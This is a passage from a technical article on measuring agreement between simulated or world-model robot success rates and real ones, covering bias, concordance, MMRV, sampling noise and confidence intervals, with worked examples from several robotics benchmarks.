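If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them should lie between the limits. On Coke Can, $s$ is 7.6 points and the limits are -28 and +3, so a simulated rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28 points below the real rate to 3 points above it. The limits are -42 and +16 on Move Near, and -38 and +18 on the drawer task.

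Their two breathing meters differed by only 2.1 litres per minute on average, so bias alone would not have revealed the problem. In their example of good agreement, two ways of measuring blood oxygen had limits of agreement of -2.0 and +2.8 percentage points, which they considered close enough for clinical use. How wide the limits can acceptably be is a practical judgement, and they recommend making it before collecting the data.

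They also recommend plotting each error against the average of the two measurements, to see whether the errors grow or shrink along the scale. Errors in success rates have to change near the ends of the scale, because a rate can't go below 0% or above 100%. RT-1 (Begin) succeeded in 13% of real Coke Can attempts, so no proxy could underrate it by 28 points. Limits calculated from mostly mid-range policies therefore describe very weak or very strong ones poorly.

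With only six policies, the limits are also imprecise. By Bland and Altman's formula, the 95% confidence interval for the lower Coke Can limit runs from about -41 to -14. The limits are still worth reporting because they are in percentage points, which readers can compare directly with the accuracy a decision needs.

### Lin's concordance coefficient

Lawrence Lin wanted a single number for agreement and introduced one in *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility* (1989). It measures how closely paired readings follow the 45-degree line through the origin, instead of any straight line:

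$$\rho_c = \frac{2r\sigma_S\sigma_R}{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_R^2 + (\bar S - \bar R)^2}$$

This equals 1 minus the ratio of the MSE to the denominator. The denominator is the MSE that two unrelated sets of scores with the same averages and spreads would have, so the coefficient compares the proxy's error with that of a random pairing.

It can also be written as $r$ times a correction factor. In the form that VSNi, a statistics software company, uses, the factor is

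$$C_b = \frac{2}{v + 1/v + u^2} \qquad v = \frac{\sigma_S}{\sigma_R} \qquad u = \frac{\bar S - \bar R}{\sqrt{\sigma_S\sigma_R}}$$

On Coke Can, $v$ is almost exactly 1 and $u^2$ is 0.159, so the factor is 0.927 and the concordance is 0.904. The concordance is 0.75 on Move Near and 0.82 on the drawer task. Concordance can never exceed the absolute value of $r$, according to NCSS's *Lins Concordance Correlation Coefficient*. According to the same guide, ten observations are enough to calculate it, but many of these studies have fewer than ten policies.

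Concordance detects some failures that *r* does not. On block stacking, *r* is 1.000 but concordance is 0.50. Li and colleagues also repeated the Coke Can test in a second physics simulator, Isaac Sim, with five policies and Variant Aggregation. They reported an *r* of 0.973 and concluded that the choice of simulator was not critical. That may be true for ranking these policies, but the choice greatly affects estimates of their success rates. Isaac Sim gave RT-1 (Converged) a success rate of 41%, compared with 90% in the original simulator under Variant Aggregation and 85% on the real robot. Over the five policies, Isaac Sim had a bias of -33 points and a concordance of 0.47.

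A wide range of policies inflates concordance, just as it inflates *r*. Among the best four Coke Can policies alone, concordance drops from 0.90 to 0.26, while the MAE rises only from 12.6 to 13.2 points.

This makes general labels risky. MedCalc, another statistics program, reproduces McBride's scale, in which values below 0.90 are poor and values from 0.90 to 0.95 are moderate. SIMPLER's agreement on Coke Can is moderate on that scale, which is too favorable a label when the simulator's success estimates are around 20 percentage points too low for two of six policies. An error in percentage points is easier to interpret and harder to inflate.

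### Good order with bad estimates, and the reverse

Suppose four policies have real success rates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95%, and a proxy predicts 10%, 30%, 50% and 65%. Every estimate is 30 points too low, but the order is unchanged and the points lie on a straight line, so $r$ and $\rho$ are both 1 and MMRV is 0.

Suppose three policies have real success rates of 50%, 52% and 54%, and a proxy predicts 53%, 52% and 51%. No estimate is off by more than 3 points, the MAE is 2 points and the bias is zero. But the proxy reverses the order, so $r$ and $\rho$ are both -1. Even concordance is -0.80, because the errors, though small, are large compared with the spread of the policies. Of the metrics that penalize the reversal, only MMRV, at 0.033, reflects how little the real success rates differ.

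That is not a coincidence. Accurate estimates do limit how serious an ordering mistake can be. Suppose every estimate is within $e$ of the truth, and the proxy misorders two policies: $i$ is really better than $j$, but the proxy scores it no higher. Then

$$R_i \le S_i + e \le S_j + e \le R_j + 2e$$

The first and last steps use the accuracy of the estimates, and the middle one uses the wrong order. So the two policies are at most $2e$ apart in reality. Since no rank violation exceeds $2e$, no policy's largest violation does either, and nor does their average:

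$$\text{MMRV} \le 2e$$

If a proxy is accurate to within 5 points for every policy, any two policies it misorders differ in real success rate by at most 10 points. But a low MMRV does not guarantee accurate estimates. In the first example, MMRV is zero and the errors are 30 points.

The bound has to use the largest error because the MAE can be much smaller. A proxy with an MAE of 5 points over six policies might be exact for five of them and wrong by 30 points for the sixth. The error for a new policy could also be larger than any error among the tested policies.

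For a biased proxy, the bound $2e$ is looser than necessary. Only the difference between two policies' errors can reverse their order, so the real gap in a misordered pair can't exceed the range of the errors. On Move Near this range is 35.4 points, and the pair that SIMPLER misorders has a real gap of 33.3. The range on Coke Can is 21.4 points, but the largest real gap in a misordered pair is 6.7.

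In Li and colleagues' drawer test of visual matching, too, equal ranking scores did not mean equally accurate success rates. MMRV was 0.087 in five of the seven versions of the scene, but the average gap between real and simulated rates in those five ranged from 19.8 to 32.8 points. The smallest of these gaps came from pasting in the real background and changing nothing else, so a team that looked only at MMRV would have missed the background's effect.

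### Testing for a shift

Li and colleagues also used the Kruskal-Wallis test to check whether simulated success rates differed from real ones. The test ranks outcomes from two or more groups together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. When the outcomes are only successes and failures, this amounts to comparing two success rates. They compared each policy's real and simulated trials and counted the policies whose difference had *p* below 0.05.

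| Task | Policies tested | Policies with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Pick Coke Can | 6 | 3 |
| Move Near | 6 | 3 |
| Open or close drawer | 6 | 2 |
| Open drawer, place apple | 6 | 0 |
| Four WidowX tasks, full success | 3 per task | 0 |

They took this as evidence that the simulator is effective, since many of the differences were not significant. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a non-significant result means only that the trials could not rule out equal rates, which happens easily with few trials. The tasks with no significant differences had the fewest real attempts, 24 or 27 per policy.

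Some of the differences that were not statistically significant are large. Octo-Base put the spoon on the towel in 33% of real attempts and 12.5% of simulated ones. On the apple task, RT-1-X succeeded in 41% of real attempts and 21% of simulated ones. With thousands of trials, even a two-point difference that is too small to matter would be significant under the same test. The size of the error and its confidence interval are more informative than the count of significant results.

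The team was right, though, that a measure of absolute performance should be reported alongside MMRV. Half of the policies on two of the three main tasks had significantly different success rates in simulation than in the real world, which is not apparent from the headline scores.

### A surgical world model that was too optimistic

*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, a paper from Nvidia and two American universities, gives the clearest demonstration that bias and ranking need separate measures. It fine-tunes Nvidia's Cosmos video model on recordings from the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot for research. Soft tissue and thread are hard to simulate with explicit physics, so a model that learns their behaviour from video is attractive.

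The evaluation covered three kinds of policy, each after half and full training, for a total of six checkpoints. The four tasks used a practice suture pad: picking up a needle, handing it from one gripper to the other, passing it through the pad, and tying a knot. Each checkpoint made ten real attempts at each task, or 240 in total. The world model started from the first camera image of each real attempt and generated three videos with different random seeds. Two people then labelled the videos.

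The team first trained the world model only on successful recordings. It often showed policies succeeding when they should have failed, for example by making the needle snap into a gripper that was out of line with it. So they recorded failed attempts as well, trained a second version on both, and compared the two. Bias is in percentage points, with its 95% interval:

| Training data | Average *r* | Average MMRV | Bias |
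|---|---|---|---|
| Successes and failures | 0.707 | 0.129 | +14.0 (8.1 to 19.9) |
| Successes only | 0.617 | 0.146 | +32.5 (26.2 to 38.8) |

Leaving out the failures more than doubled the bias, and the two intervals don't overlap. MMRV hardly changed. The per-task results are mixed, although the paper states that the successes-only model did worse on every task and metric. Without failures, MMRV was better on the handover task (0.183 against 0.217) and knot tying (0.017 against 0.050), the same on needle pickup, and much worse on passing the needle through the pad (0.317 against 0.183). So there is strong evidence that including failures reduces the bias, but only weak evidence that it improves the ranking.

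A simple model suggests why. Suppose the world model turns a fraction $f$ of real failures into successes, and a fraction $g$ of real successes into failures. A policy with a real success rate of $R$ then gets a score of

$$S = R(1-g) + (1-R)f = f + (1 - f - g)R$$

If $f$ and $g$ are the same for every policy and add up to less than 1, the estimated success rate increases linearly with the true rate, so the ranking is preserved. With $f$ at 40% and $g$ at zero, policies with true success rates of 20% and 80% score 52% and 88%. The weak policy gains 32 points and the strong one only 8, because the weak policy has more failures that the model can count as successes. In practice, $f$ will vary between policies, and sampling noise can more easily reverse the narrower gap, so the ranking will probably contain some errors.

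The researchers also trained a classifier to label the generated videos automatically. Compared with human labels, it reduced the average MMRV from 0.129 to 0.096 but raised the bias from 14.0 to 15.3 points. The classifier is therefore better by MMRV and marginally worse by bias, though the difference in bias is well within its uncertainty.

In a smaller test, the team ran one policy on parts of a gallbladder operation on pig tissue. It succeeded in seven of nine real trials and eight of nine generated ones. Ranking and correlation across policies require more than one policy, so this test can only compare absolute success rates, and nine trials are far too few to establish that they agree.

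### Veo and DreamTrue

World models can also underestimate success rates. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Google DeepMind team tested eight versions of a policy on a two-armed robot, in scenes and tasks similar to those in the training data. The instructions varied more, and some contained spelling mistakes or were in another language. The video model ranked the policies accurately. Its predicted success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones but were lower. The paper refers readers to its limitations, which include trouble generating contact with small objects.

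Evaluators have to measure the direction of each proxy's bias, even when the proxies are built in similar ways. The direction matters most when a proxy is used to help approve a policy, because a proxy that overestimates success can make an unsafe policy look acceptable.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTrue*, tried to reduce optimism without recording new failures on a robot. They altered the movements in existing recordings so that, for example, a grasp might miss, and had their world model generate the resulting video. They had no real video of the altered movements for comparison, but a viewer can still spot defects such as an object rising with a gripper that never closed on it. They trained a second model on human labels of such defects and used its predictions to improve the world model. In a test with altered movements, the share of videos with implausible interactions fell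 from 48% to 6%.

They then compared the finished model with Ctrl-World on 240 recorded attempts, ten for each of the 24 combinations of four policies, three two-armed tasks, and two texture conditions (ordinary and altered).

| World model | MAE | Bias | Spearman $\rho$ | False successes | False failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-World | 12.9 points | +5.4 points | 0.850 | 26 | 13 |
| DreamTrue | 7.1 points | +0.4 points | 0.937 | 12 | 11 |

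When every generated attempt has a counterpart, the bias is the number of false successes minus the number of false failures, divided by the number of attempts. For DreamTrue this is one in 240, or 0.4 points. The model was wrong on 23 attempts, but the bias is nearly zero because the two kinds of mistake almost cancel. The MAE of 7.1 points better describes how far off a typical estimate was, although some mistakes also cancelled within groups of ten.

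The improvement is substantial, but three features of the test limit what can be concluded about real robots. The true outcomes came from RoboTwin, a conventional simulator, not hardware. The world models replayed complete sequences of actions that the policies had already chosen in that simulator, so no policy had to react to a flawed generated image. The test also did not include DreamTrue before its extra training. DreamTrue's training data contained RoboTwin recordings, whereas Bardhan and colleagues describe Ctrl-World as trained on DROID, a collection of real robot recordings. Some of the drop from 12.9 to 7.1 points may therefore come from training on RoboTwin data rather than the new method.

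## Sampling noise and small sets of policies

An agreement score can be too high or too low by chance, for two reasons. Each success rate comes from a limited number of rollouts, so it may be several points away from the policy's true rate. The score also comes from a handful of policies, and a different handful might have given a different result. More rollouts per policy reduce the first error but not the second.

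### Noise in the success rates

If a policy's true success rate is $p$ and its $n$ rollouts are independent, the measured rate has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error of a measured success rate is roughly how far that rate typically falls from the true one. For a policy that succeeds half the time, it is 22 percentage points with 5 rollouts, 10 points with 25 rollouts, and 6 points with 75 rollouts. The standard error of the difference between two policies is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

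On Pick Coke Can, RT-1 (Converged) succeeded in 64 of 75 real attempts and RT-1 (15%) in 69. The standard errors of the two success rates are 4.1 and 3.1 percentage points, and the standard error of their difference is 5.1. The gap of 6.7 points is therefore only 1.3 standard errors, and two equally good policies would differ by at least that much about one time in five. The other two pairs that SIMPLER misorders on this task are even closer. All of the task's MMRV of 0.031 therefore comes from pairs whose real success rates are too close to rank reliably, and the simulator's order may be correct.

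Simulated rates are noisy too. Here are the widest misordered pairs on four SIMPLER tasks, with each gap also expressed in standard errors:

| Task | Pair | Real gap | Simulated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick Coke Can | RT-1 (15%), RT-1 (Converged) | 6.7 points (1.3 SE) | 14.7 points (4.4 SE) |
| Move Near | Octo-Base, RT-1 (Begin) | 33.3 points (5.2 SE) | 0.8 points (0.5 SE) |
| Open or close drawer | RT-1 (15%), RT-1-X | 16.7 points (1.9 SE) | 3.2 points (0.7 SE) |
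| Put carrot on plate | Octo-Base, Octo-Small | 16.7 points (1.6 SE) | 1.4 points (0.3 SE) |

On Move Near, unlike on Coke Can, the real order of the pair is clear but the simulated order is uncertain. If the simulator's true success rates equaled the observed rates, about three in ten repeats with new starting positions would order the pair correctly. In those repeats, MMRV would be zero instead of 0.111. On the carrot task, the simulated gap is one success in 72 attempts.

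These standard errors are approximate. The simulator reuses each starting position with several arm colours, so its rollouts are not fully independent and its true standard errors are probably larger. In the real trials, every policy was tested on the same 75 can positions. If the policies tend to fail at the same positions, the standard error of the difference between them is smaller than the formula gives, but checking this requires the outcome of every trial, not just the totals.

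### Real trials needed to separate two policies

For a test at the usual 5% level to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each policy needs about

$$n \approx 7.85\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

rollouts. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number. If the two RT-1 checkpoints really succeed 85.3% and 92.0% of the time, it would take about 350 rollouts each to show it.

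Few robotics studies run that many trials. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, put the usual number at 10 to 60 per setting. They ran Octo and OpenVLA 100 times each on a real carrot-and-plate task. Octo succeeded 68% of the time and OpenVLA 76%, but they could not determine which was better with any of their tests. Even a near-optimal test given the two rates in advance would have had only about a 50% chance of detecting the difference with 200 trials per policy, and would have needed about 500 for an 80% chance.

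Large gaps in success rate take far fewer trials to confirm than small ones. When two checkpoints of a towel-folding policy succeeded 56% and 92% of the time, the tests each detected the difference within 17 to 23 trials.

If a tester runs 50 trials, finds no significant difference, and then adds 50 more, an ordinary test is no longer valid, because each extra look at the data is another chance to find a difference that isn't there. Snyder and colleagues propose a sequential test, STEP, that allows repeated looks. The tester sets a maximum number of trials and an overall limit on the risk of a false positive, such as 5%. STEP divides this risk evenly among the possible trials and calculates in advance which combinations of successes justify stopping. It needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods.

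The team also compared Octo-Small and Octo-Base in SIMPLER's simulator, with a stricter limit of 1%. STEP needed 36 rollouts per policy when the success rates were 38.6% and 8.4%, 131 when they were 56.4% and 40.0%, and 225 when they were 3.0% and zero. A few dozen rollouts can therefore be too few in simulation too.

Comparing several policies over several tasks multiplies these numbers. *SimFoundry* cites a Toyota Research Institute study of large behavior models (policies trained on many tasks) to support the point that rigorous comparisons can take thousands of trials. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura et al., 2024) instead aims to guarantee a minimum level of performance for one policy from as few rollouts as possible.

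### The effect of noise on correlations and MMRV

Random error in either list of success rates tends to pull a correlation towards zero. Charles Spearman, who also devised the rank correlation, gave the formula for this attenuation:

$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{q_R\,q_S}$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation that unlimited rollouts would give. The reliabilities $q_R$ and $q_S$ are the shares of the variance in the real and simulated rates that come from true differences between policies. The estimate of each reliability is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared standard error to the observed variance.

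Over all six Coke Can policies, the real success rates have a reliability of 0.985, so sampling noise hardly matters. Over the best four, the reliability is 0.71, and even a perfect, noise-free proxy would have an expected *r* of only about 0.84. Correcting for noise in both the real and simulated rates raises SIMPLER's *r* over those four from 0.62 to about 0.75, although this is a rough estimate because it uses only four policies. Over the best three, whose order SIMPLER reverses, the estimated reliability is zero, because their real rates differ no more than the rates of three equally good policies typically would.

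The next table gives the *r* that a perfect proxy could expect if the policies' true success rates average 50%:

| Standard deviation of true rates | 25 real rollouts each | 75 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 10 points | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 5 points | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.90 |

A low correlation among similar policies may thus say more about the real trials than about the proxy. (Range restriction lowers *r* further if the proxy has errors of its own.)

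Noise affects MMRV differently because MMRV cannot be negative. Chance errors therefore can't cancel out, and even a perfect proxy has a positive expected score. Suppose two policies have true success rates of 80% and 85%, and a proxy gives exactly those rates. With 25 real rollouts per policy, the worse policy will have the higher measured success rate about a quarter of the time, and MMRV will then equal the gap between the two measured rates. The average MMRV is about 0.022 with 25 rollouts per policy and 0.007 with 75. An MMRV of 0.02 from 25 rollouts per policy may therefore be due entirely to sampling noise.

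### Intervals for a correlation over few policies

Even perfectly measured success rates would leave the second source of uncertainty, the choice of policies. Ronald Fisher's method gives an interval for *r*. It converts *r* to a scale on which its error is roughly normal,

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

then takes $z \pm 1.96/\sqrt{N-3}$ as the 95% interval and converts both ends back. For Move Near, *r* is 0.855 over six policies, so *z* is 1.27 and the margin is 1.13. The interval for *r* runs from 0.14 to 0.98. The data fit a nearly perfect simulator, but also one that is barely better than useless. On Coke Can, where *r* is 0.976, the interval is 0.79 to 1.00.

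For an *r* of 0.90, the interval depends on the number of policies as follows:

| Policies | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% interval | -0.45 to 1.00 | 0.09 to 0.99 | 0.33 to 0.99 | 0.53 to 0.98 | 0.73 to 0.97 |

With three policies, the margin has a zero in its denominator and the method gives no interval.

Fisher's method assumes that the policies are independent draws from one large population, in which real and simulated rates follow a joint normal distribution. Neither assumption fits SIMPLER well. Three of its six policies come from a single training run, and on Coke Can four strong policies score far higher than two weak ones. Pooling policies and tasks can also overstate $N$. The 16 method-task pairs in *H2RBench* come from only four methods, so they are not independent observations. The intervals are therefore only a rough guide to how uncertain a correlation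 based on a few policies is.

### Exact chance probabilities

For rank-based scores, it's possible to calculate exactly how often guessing would do as well. Five untied policies have 120 possible orders, and a proxy with no information is equally likely to produce any of them:

| Spearman $\rho$ at least | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders out of 120 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 14 | 21 | 27 |
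| Chance | 0.8% | 4.2% | 6.7% | 11.7% | 17.5% | 22.5% |

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* tests five policies, and several of its values of $\rho$ are 0.7 or lower. A random ordering of five policies would reach 0.7 or higher about one time in nine. The chance that a random ordering gives a perfect correlation is 1 in 24 with four policies and 1 in 6 with three.

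The same permutation test works for MMRV. It recomputes MMRV for every possible assignment of the proxy scores to the policies and counts how often the value is as low as the observed one. On Coke Can, 7 of the 720 orders (about 1%) give an MMRV of 0.031 or less, while 37 (5%) reach SIMPLER's $\rho$ of 0.77. The simulator's result is harder to attribute to chance when measured by MMRV because it misordered only policies with similar real success rates.

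Beating chance is a low bar, however, when the set mixes working policies with broken ones.

### Resampling trials and policies

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data already collected. What it measures depends on what the researcher resamples.

Rollout noise can be measured by resampling the outcomes. Each repetition draws *n* outcomes at random with replacement from each policy's *n* outcomes, both in reality and in the proxy, then recomputes the success rates and the agreement score. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form an interval. If all the policies share the same starting positions, it is better to resample positions and keep each position's outcomes together.

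When a policy has no successes, every bootstrap resample gives it a success rate of zero, as if that rate were known exactly. Bootstrapped MMRVs also tend to be too high, because resampling adds noise to rates that were already noisy.

The effect of the policy set can be measured by resampling whole policies instead. This works poorly with six policies because a resample contains, on average, only four different ones. On Coke Can, 9% of resamples would leave out both weak policies, which narrows the range of performance as well as changing the sample.

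A simpler check is to leave out each policy in turn. On Move Near, *r* stays between 0.85 and 0.94 whichever policy is left out. MMRV drops to zero without Octo-Base or RT-1 (Begin), and rises to 0.133 if any other policy is left out. The check doesn't give a confidence interval, but it quickly shows whether a score depends on one or two policies.

### Testing the difference between two proxies

If two proxies have been compared with the same real trials, researchers can judge whether one is better by computing the difference between their scores within each resample. This is better than checking whether their separate intervals overlap, which wastes information because much of the noise is common to both.

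Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, correlated simulated and real success rates for five world models. Most video world models work on compressed images, and the researchers tested whether it helps to train the compression so that the next compressed image is easy to predict. Three policies (OpenVLA, Octo and RT-1-X) attempted 17 tasks inside each world model, and an AI model judged success. Each correlation therefore covered 51 policy-task pairs.

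Their bootstrap draws 17 tasks with replacement, 10,000 times, and keeps all three policies' results for a task together. Treating the 51 pairs as independent would ignore the fact that a hard task tends to be hard for every policy. Here are the results for the standard world model and the version trained for predictability, with standard errors. Sampling steps are the rounds of refinement used to generate the images, and fewer steps are cheaper:

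| Sampling steps | Standard, *r* | Predictable, *r* | Difference | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51 ± 0.10 | 0.62 ± 0.07 | +0.11 ± 0.07 | 0.076 |
| 2 | 0.21 ± 0.07 | 0.67 ± 0.07 | +0.45 ± 0.07 | below 0.001 |

At 10 steps, the evidence for an improvement is only suggestive. Combining the two standard errors as if the samples were independent would give a standard error of 0.12 for the difference instead of 0.07. The benefit of pairing is even clearer for another model at 2 steps, which had an *r* of 0.15, against 0.21 for the standard model. Each *r* has a standard error of 0.07, but the standard error of the difference is only 0.02, and *p* is 0.007.

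The large improvement at 2 steps is convincing for these three policies, but it may not carry over to others. Scardecchia and Yang trace most of the standard model's drop to its comparison between policies. At 2 steps, it ranks Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of the real order. The bootstrap resamples tasks but not policies, so a *p* below 0.001 means the result is stable across similar tasks. It doesn't measure how often the model would misrank a different set of policies. The researchers note that the intervals also leave out variation between training runs, because they tested only one trained copy of each world model.

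Resampling also can't detect a systematic error. In a check on 48 real robot videos, the AI judge recognised all 24 successes but also labelled 6 of the 24 failures as successes. A bootstrap would reproduce that leniency in every resample.

### SimFoundry's seven tasks

*SimFoundry*, which builds simulated scenes from a video of the real one, reports an average *r* of 0.911 and an average MMRV of 0.018 over seven tasks and five policies. Only four of the tasks include all five policies. The other three were too hard for policies without task-specific training, so the team fine-tuned three policies for them. Each policy made 25 attempts per task, with each object's starting positions spread over a five-by-five grid. The last column gives the widest real gap between two policies that the simulator misordered or tied:

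| Task | Policies | *r* | MMRV | Widest gap, in real successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Dishware | 3 | 0.883 | 0.000 | none |
| Store Marker | 3 | 0.915 | 0.000 | none |
| Throw Away Trash | 3 | 0.910 | 0.067 | 5 of 25 |
| Serve Fruits | 5 | 0.960 | 0.016 | 1 of 25 |
| Cup in Bowl | 5 | 0.907 | 0.016 | 2 of 25 |
| Marker in Cup | 5 | 0.995 | 0.008 | 1 of 25 |
| Clear Table | 5 | 0.810 | 0.016 | 2 of 25 |

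On the five-policy tasks, every gap is one or two real successes, well within the noise, so the real trials give no good evidence that the simulator misordered any policies. The correlations are much less certain, with Fisher's interval for Clear Table running from -0.25 to 0.99.

The Throw Away Trash task accounts for more than half of the total MMRV, and its scores depend on a single successful simulated rollout. The three policies succeeded in 5, 12 and 0 of 25 real attempts, and in 0, 1 and 0 simulated ones. Without that one simulated success, *r* would be undefined and the task's MMRV would be 0.253, as happened in PolaRiS, the rival simulator in the study, where all three policies failed every attempt.

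The team also started the simulated policies partway through a task. Average *r* on the three-policy tasks rose from 0.902 to 0.951. With three policies and unrelated, normally distributed scores, *r* would exceed 0.95 about one time in ten, so the rise is weak evidence of an improvement.

The comparison with PolaRiS is more reliable because both simulators were tested with the same policies and real results. *SimFoundry* had the lower MMRV on all seven tasks. If the two were equally good and the tasks independent, the chance of that would be 1 in 128. The same policies recur across tasks, so the true probability is higher, but luck is still an unlikely explanation. A bigger concern is whether the test was fair, because *SimFoundry* built the PolaRiS scenes itself and left out the brief fine-tuning on simulated data that *PolaRiS* found crucial for a good correlation.

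## Policies, tasks and conditions that a score covers

The points in a correlation can be policies within one task, as in most of SIMPLER's results, but also combinations of policy and task, versions of a scene, or batches of trials. The choice changes the meaning of a high correlation:

| Each point is | A high correlation means that the proxy tracks |
|---|---|
| a policy, within one task | which policies are better at that task |
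| a policy-task pair | a mixture of which policies are better and which tasks are easier |
| a test condition, for one policy | which changes hurt that policy most |
| a batch of trials | differences between policies, and between batches of the same policy |
| a single trial | which attempts succeed |

The last of these is the strictest. Suppose a policy succeeds from half of 100 starting positions on the robot and from half of them in the proxy, but the two halves are unrelated. The success rates match exactly, and the correlation between trials is zero. This proxy could still estimate the success rate, but it would be useless for finding the positions from which the robot fails. In practice the correlation can't reach 1, because two real attempts from the same position may end differently.

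### Pooling tasks

Here is an invented proxy that ranks three policies in reverse order on both an easy task and a hard one:

| | Easy task, real | Easy task, proxy | Hard task, real | Hard task, proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Policy 2 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Policy 3 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Within each task, *r* is -1. Over all six points together, it is 0.97. The overall average is 0.5 in both lists, and each task's average is 0.35 away from it, so the difference between the tasks contributes 6 × 0.35² = 0.735 to the numerator of *r*. The reversed order within the tasks subtracts only 0.010:

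$$r = \frac{0.735 - 0.010}{0.735 + 0.010} = 0.97$$

The proxy's scores show which task is easier but give no useful information about the policies. Pooled Spearman $\rho$ is lower, at 0.54, and MMRV is 0.083 whether or not the tasks are pooled.

Pooling can also make a good proxy score badly. If the proxy ranked the policies correctly within each task but gave them higher scores on the hard task than on the easy one, *r* could be 1 within each task and -0.97 over all six points. MMRV would be 0 within each task and 0.75 pooled.

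The remedy is to compute the score within each task, or to subtract each task's average from both lists before correlating them. Pooling tasks is appropriate when the question is which tasks a robot can do at all, because task difficulty is then part of the answer.

*H2RBench* pools its 16 method-task pairs to compute *r* and $\rho$, but not MMRV, and reports an *r* of 0.894. The tasks differ greatly in difficulty. With the maximum number of human demonstrations, the four methods averaged 65% success in simulation at putting a mug on a plate and 56% at stacking bowls, but only 13% at fitting a donut onto a peg and 13% at putting toys in a box. These differences between tasks account for 73% of the variance in the simulated success rates. If the real rates are spread in a similar way, a proxy that predicted the task's average success rate for every method would have an *r* of about 0.85, the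 square root of 0.73, without distinguishing between the methods.

The MMRV values are better evidence about the methods. They are zero for the mug task, 0.037 for the peg, 0.033 for the toys and 0.171 for stacking. Leaving out stacking lowers the average MMRV from 0.060 to 0.023 but changes *r* only from 0.894 to 0.887. The pooled correlation therefore barely reflects stacking, the task on which the simulator ranks methods worst.

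The points in *H2RBench* also represent methods, not individual policies. For each method, *H2RBench* trains one policy on simulated robot demonstrations and another on real ones, then tests the first in simulation and the second on a real robot, so a mismatch between their results may come from the training data. Leaving out AMPLIFY, a method that predicts motion tracks from video, lowers MMRV from 0.060 to 0.007. *H2RBench* attributes AMPLIFY's mismatch to its need for smooth demonstrations. A motion planner produced the simulated demonstrations, while people produced the real ones by steering the arm, which made them less smooth.

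In *PHYSICAL CANVAS*, Xing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) calculate a separate correlation for each of four tasks. Their world model generates touch-sensor readings as well as camera images. For each task, they tested three policies on three batches of 20 scenes, collected at different times, which gives nine points per correlation. After they trained the model further so that its generated attempts succeeded or failed as the real ones had, the average of the four correlations rose from 0.602 to 0.885.

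The comparison is fair because both versions of the model were tested on the same policies and tasks. But nine batches from three policies are little evidence of how the model would score a fourth policy, and a success rate from 20 scenes has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points. Large gaps between policies can also produce a high *r* even if the model predicts success rates only roughly. On the Rubik's Cube task, one policy never succeeded on the real robot and another succeeded about half the time, and the correlation was already close to its maximum before the extra training. Xing and colleagues also train policies inside the world model, and agreement measured beforehand may weaken once a policy learns to exploit the model's errors.

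### SIMPLER with six other policies

Zhou and colleagues tested whether SIMPLER's agreement with reality carries over to other policies. They ran six policies on a WidowX arm and in simulation, with 50 attempts per task in each. Two tasks used SIMPLER's existing scene of a sink and a basket, and for the other two they built a drawer scene by following SIMPLER's instructions. Here are the success rates in percent, with *r* calculated from the published counts:

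| Policy | Open drawer, real | Open drawer, sim | Close drawer, real | Close drawer, sim | Eggplant to basket, real | Eggplant to basket, sim | Eggplant to sink, real | Eggplant to sink, sim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 80 | 64 | 92 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Open π0 | 48 | 68 | 90 | 48 | 14 | 90 | 94 | 12 |
| MiniVLA | 64 | 60 | 98 | 46 | 76 | 20 | 0 | 4 |
| SuSIE | 4 | 0 | 26 | 82 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
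| Octo | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| SuSIE-LL | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ***r*** | 0.94 | | 0.27 | | 0.13 | | 0.85 | |

SIMPLER had ranked all three of its original WidowX policies correctly on the basket task. Among these six policies, it gave Open π0 a success rate of 90% on that task, when the real rate was 14%. Excluding Open π0 would raise *r* on the task from 0.13 to 0.68. On the close-drawer task, SIMPLER's worst errors were underestimating OpenVLA's success rate by 88 percentage points and overestimating SuSIE's by 56.

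Zhou and colleagues conclude that SIMPLER's reliability depends on the policy, because the remaining differences between simulation and reality affect some policies more than others. SIMPLER's errors are much too large to be sampling noise. Unreliable real-world results are also an implausible explanation, because their automated trials on the same robots agreed closely with the human-run ones, with an average *r* of 0.942 and an MMRV of 0.015.

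The *r* of 0.85 on the sink task is weaker evidence of the simulator's validity than it appears. Only Open π0 succeeded on the real task. It also had the highest success rate in simulation, but that rate was 12%, compared with 94% in reality.

In the same results, the correlation varies greatly with the choice of points. The average of the four task correlations is 0.55. Pooling all 24 policy-task pairs gives 0.45. Averaging each policy's success over the four tasks and correlating the six averages gives 0.82. This last figure is high partly because SIMPLER's two largest errors for Open π0, +76 and -82 points, nearly cancel when averaged. A paper could report any of the three as SIMPLER's correlation, but all of them would mislead a reader interested in one particular task.

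### Five newer policies in three simulators

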